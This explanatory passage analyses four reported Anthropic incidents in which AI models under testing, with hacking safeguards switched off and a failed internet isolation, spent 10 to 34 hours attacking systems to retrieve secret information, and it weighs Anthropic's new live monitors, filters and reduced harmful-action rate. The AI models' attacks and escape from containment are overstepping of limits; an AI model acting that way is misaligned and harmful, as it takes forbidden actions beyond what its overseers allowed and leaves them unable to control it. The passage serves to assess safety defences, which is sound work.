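In Anthropic's four incidents, the designed barriers did very little. The isolation from the internet failed, and the safeguards against hacking were off because testers wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic learned what had happened only when it searched its records, in one case seven months later. The internal research model stopped on its own, but when researchers re-ran its attempt from earlier points, it kept attacking in most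 of the re-runs. Anthropic suggests that the good outcome may have been lucky.

The harm seems to have stayed limited mainly because the models' goals were narrow. Each tried only to retrieve one piece of secret information. Nobody had designed this limit as a safety measure. A model with the same access and a more destructive task could have done much more damage, so these cases count as mostly luck.

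Anthropic can fairly reply that ordinary users never get a model with its safeguards switched off. It has also checked its current defences against the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and the filters that come with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. This is encouraging, but incidents Anthropic already knows about are the easiest test its defences will face. The company acknowledges that it did not anticipate these incidents in its earlier tests and that its current tests probably have other gaps.

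The drop from 80 to 30 percent is the best sign that developers can learn from such failures. These failures were recoverable, and Anthropic changed its training, its monitoring and its rules for outside testers. But 30 percent is still high if the other barriers fail. If models behave in the real world as they do in the replica, three more mistakes like the one that left the internet connection open would create about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of at least one seriously harmful action.
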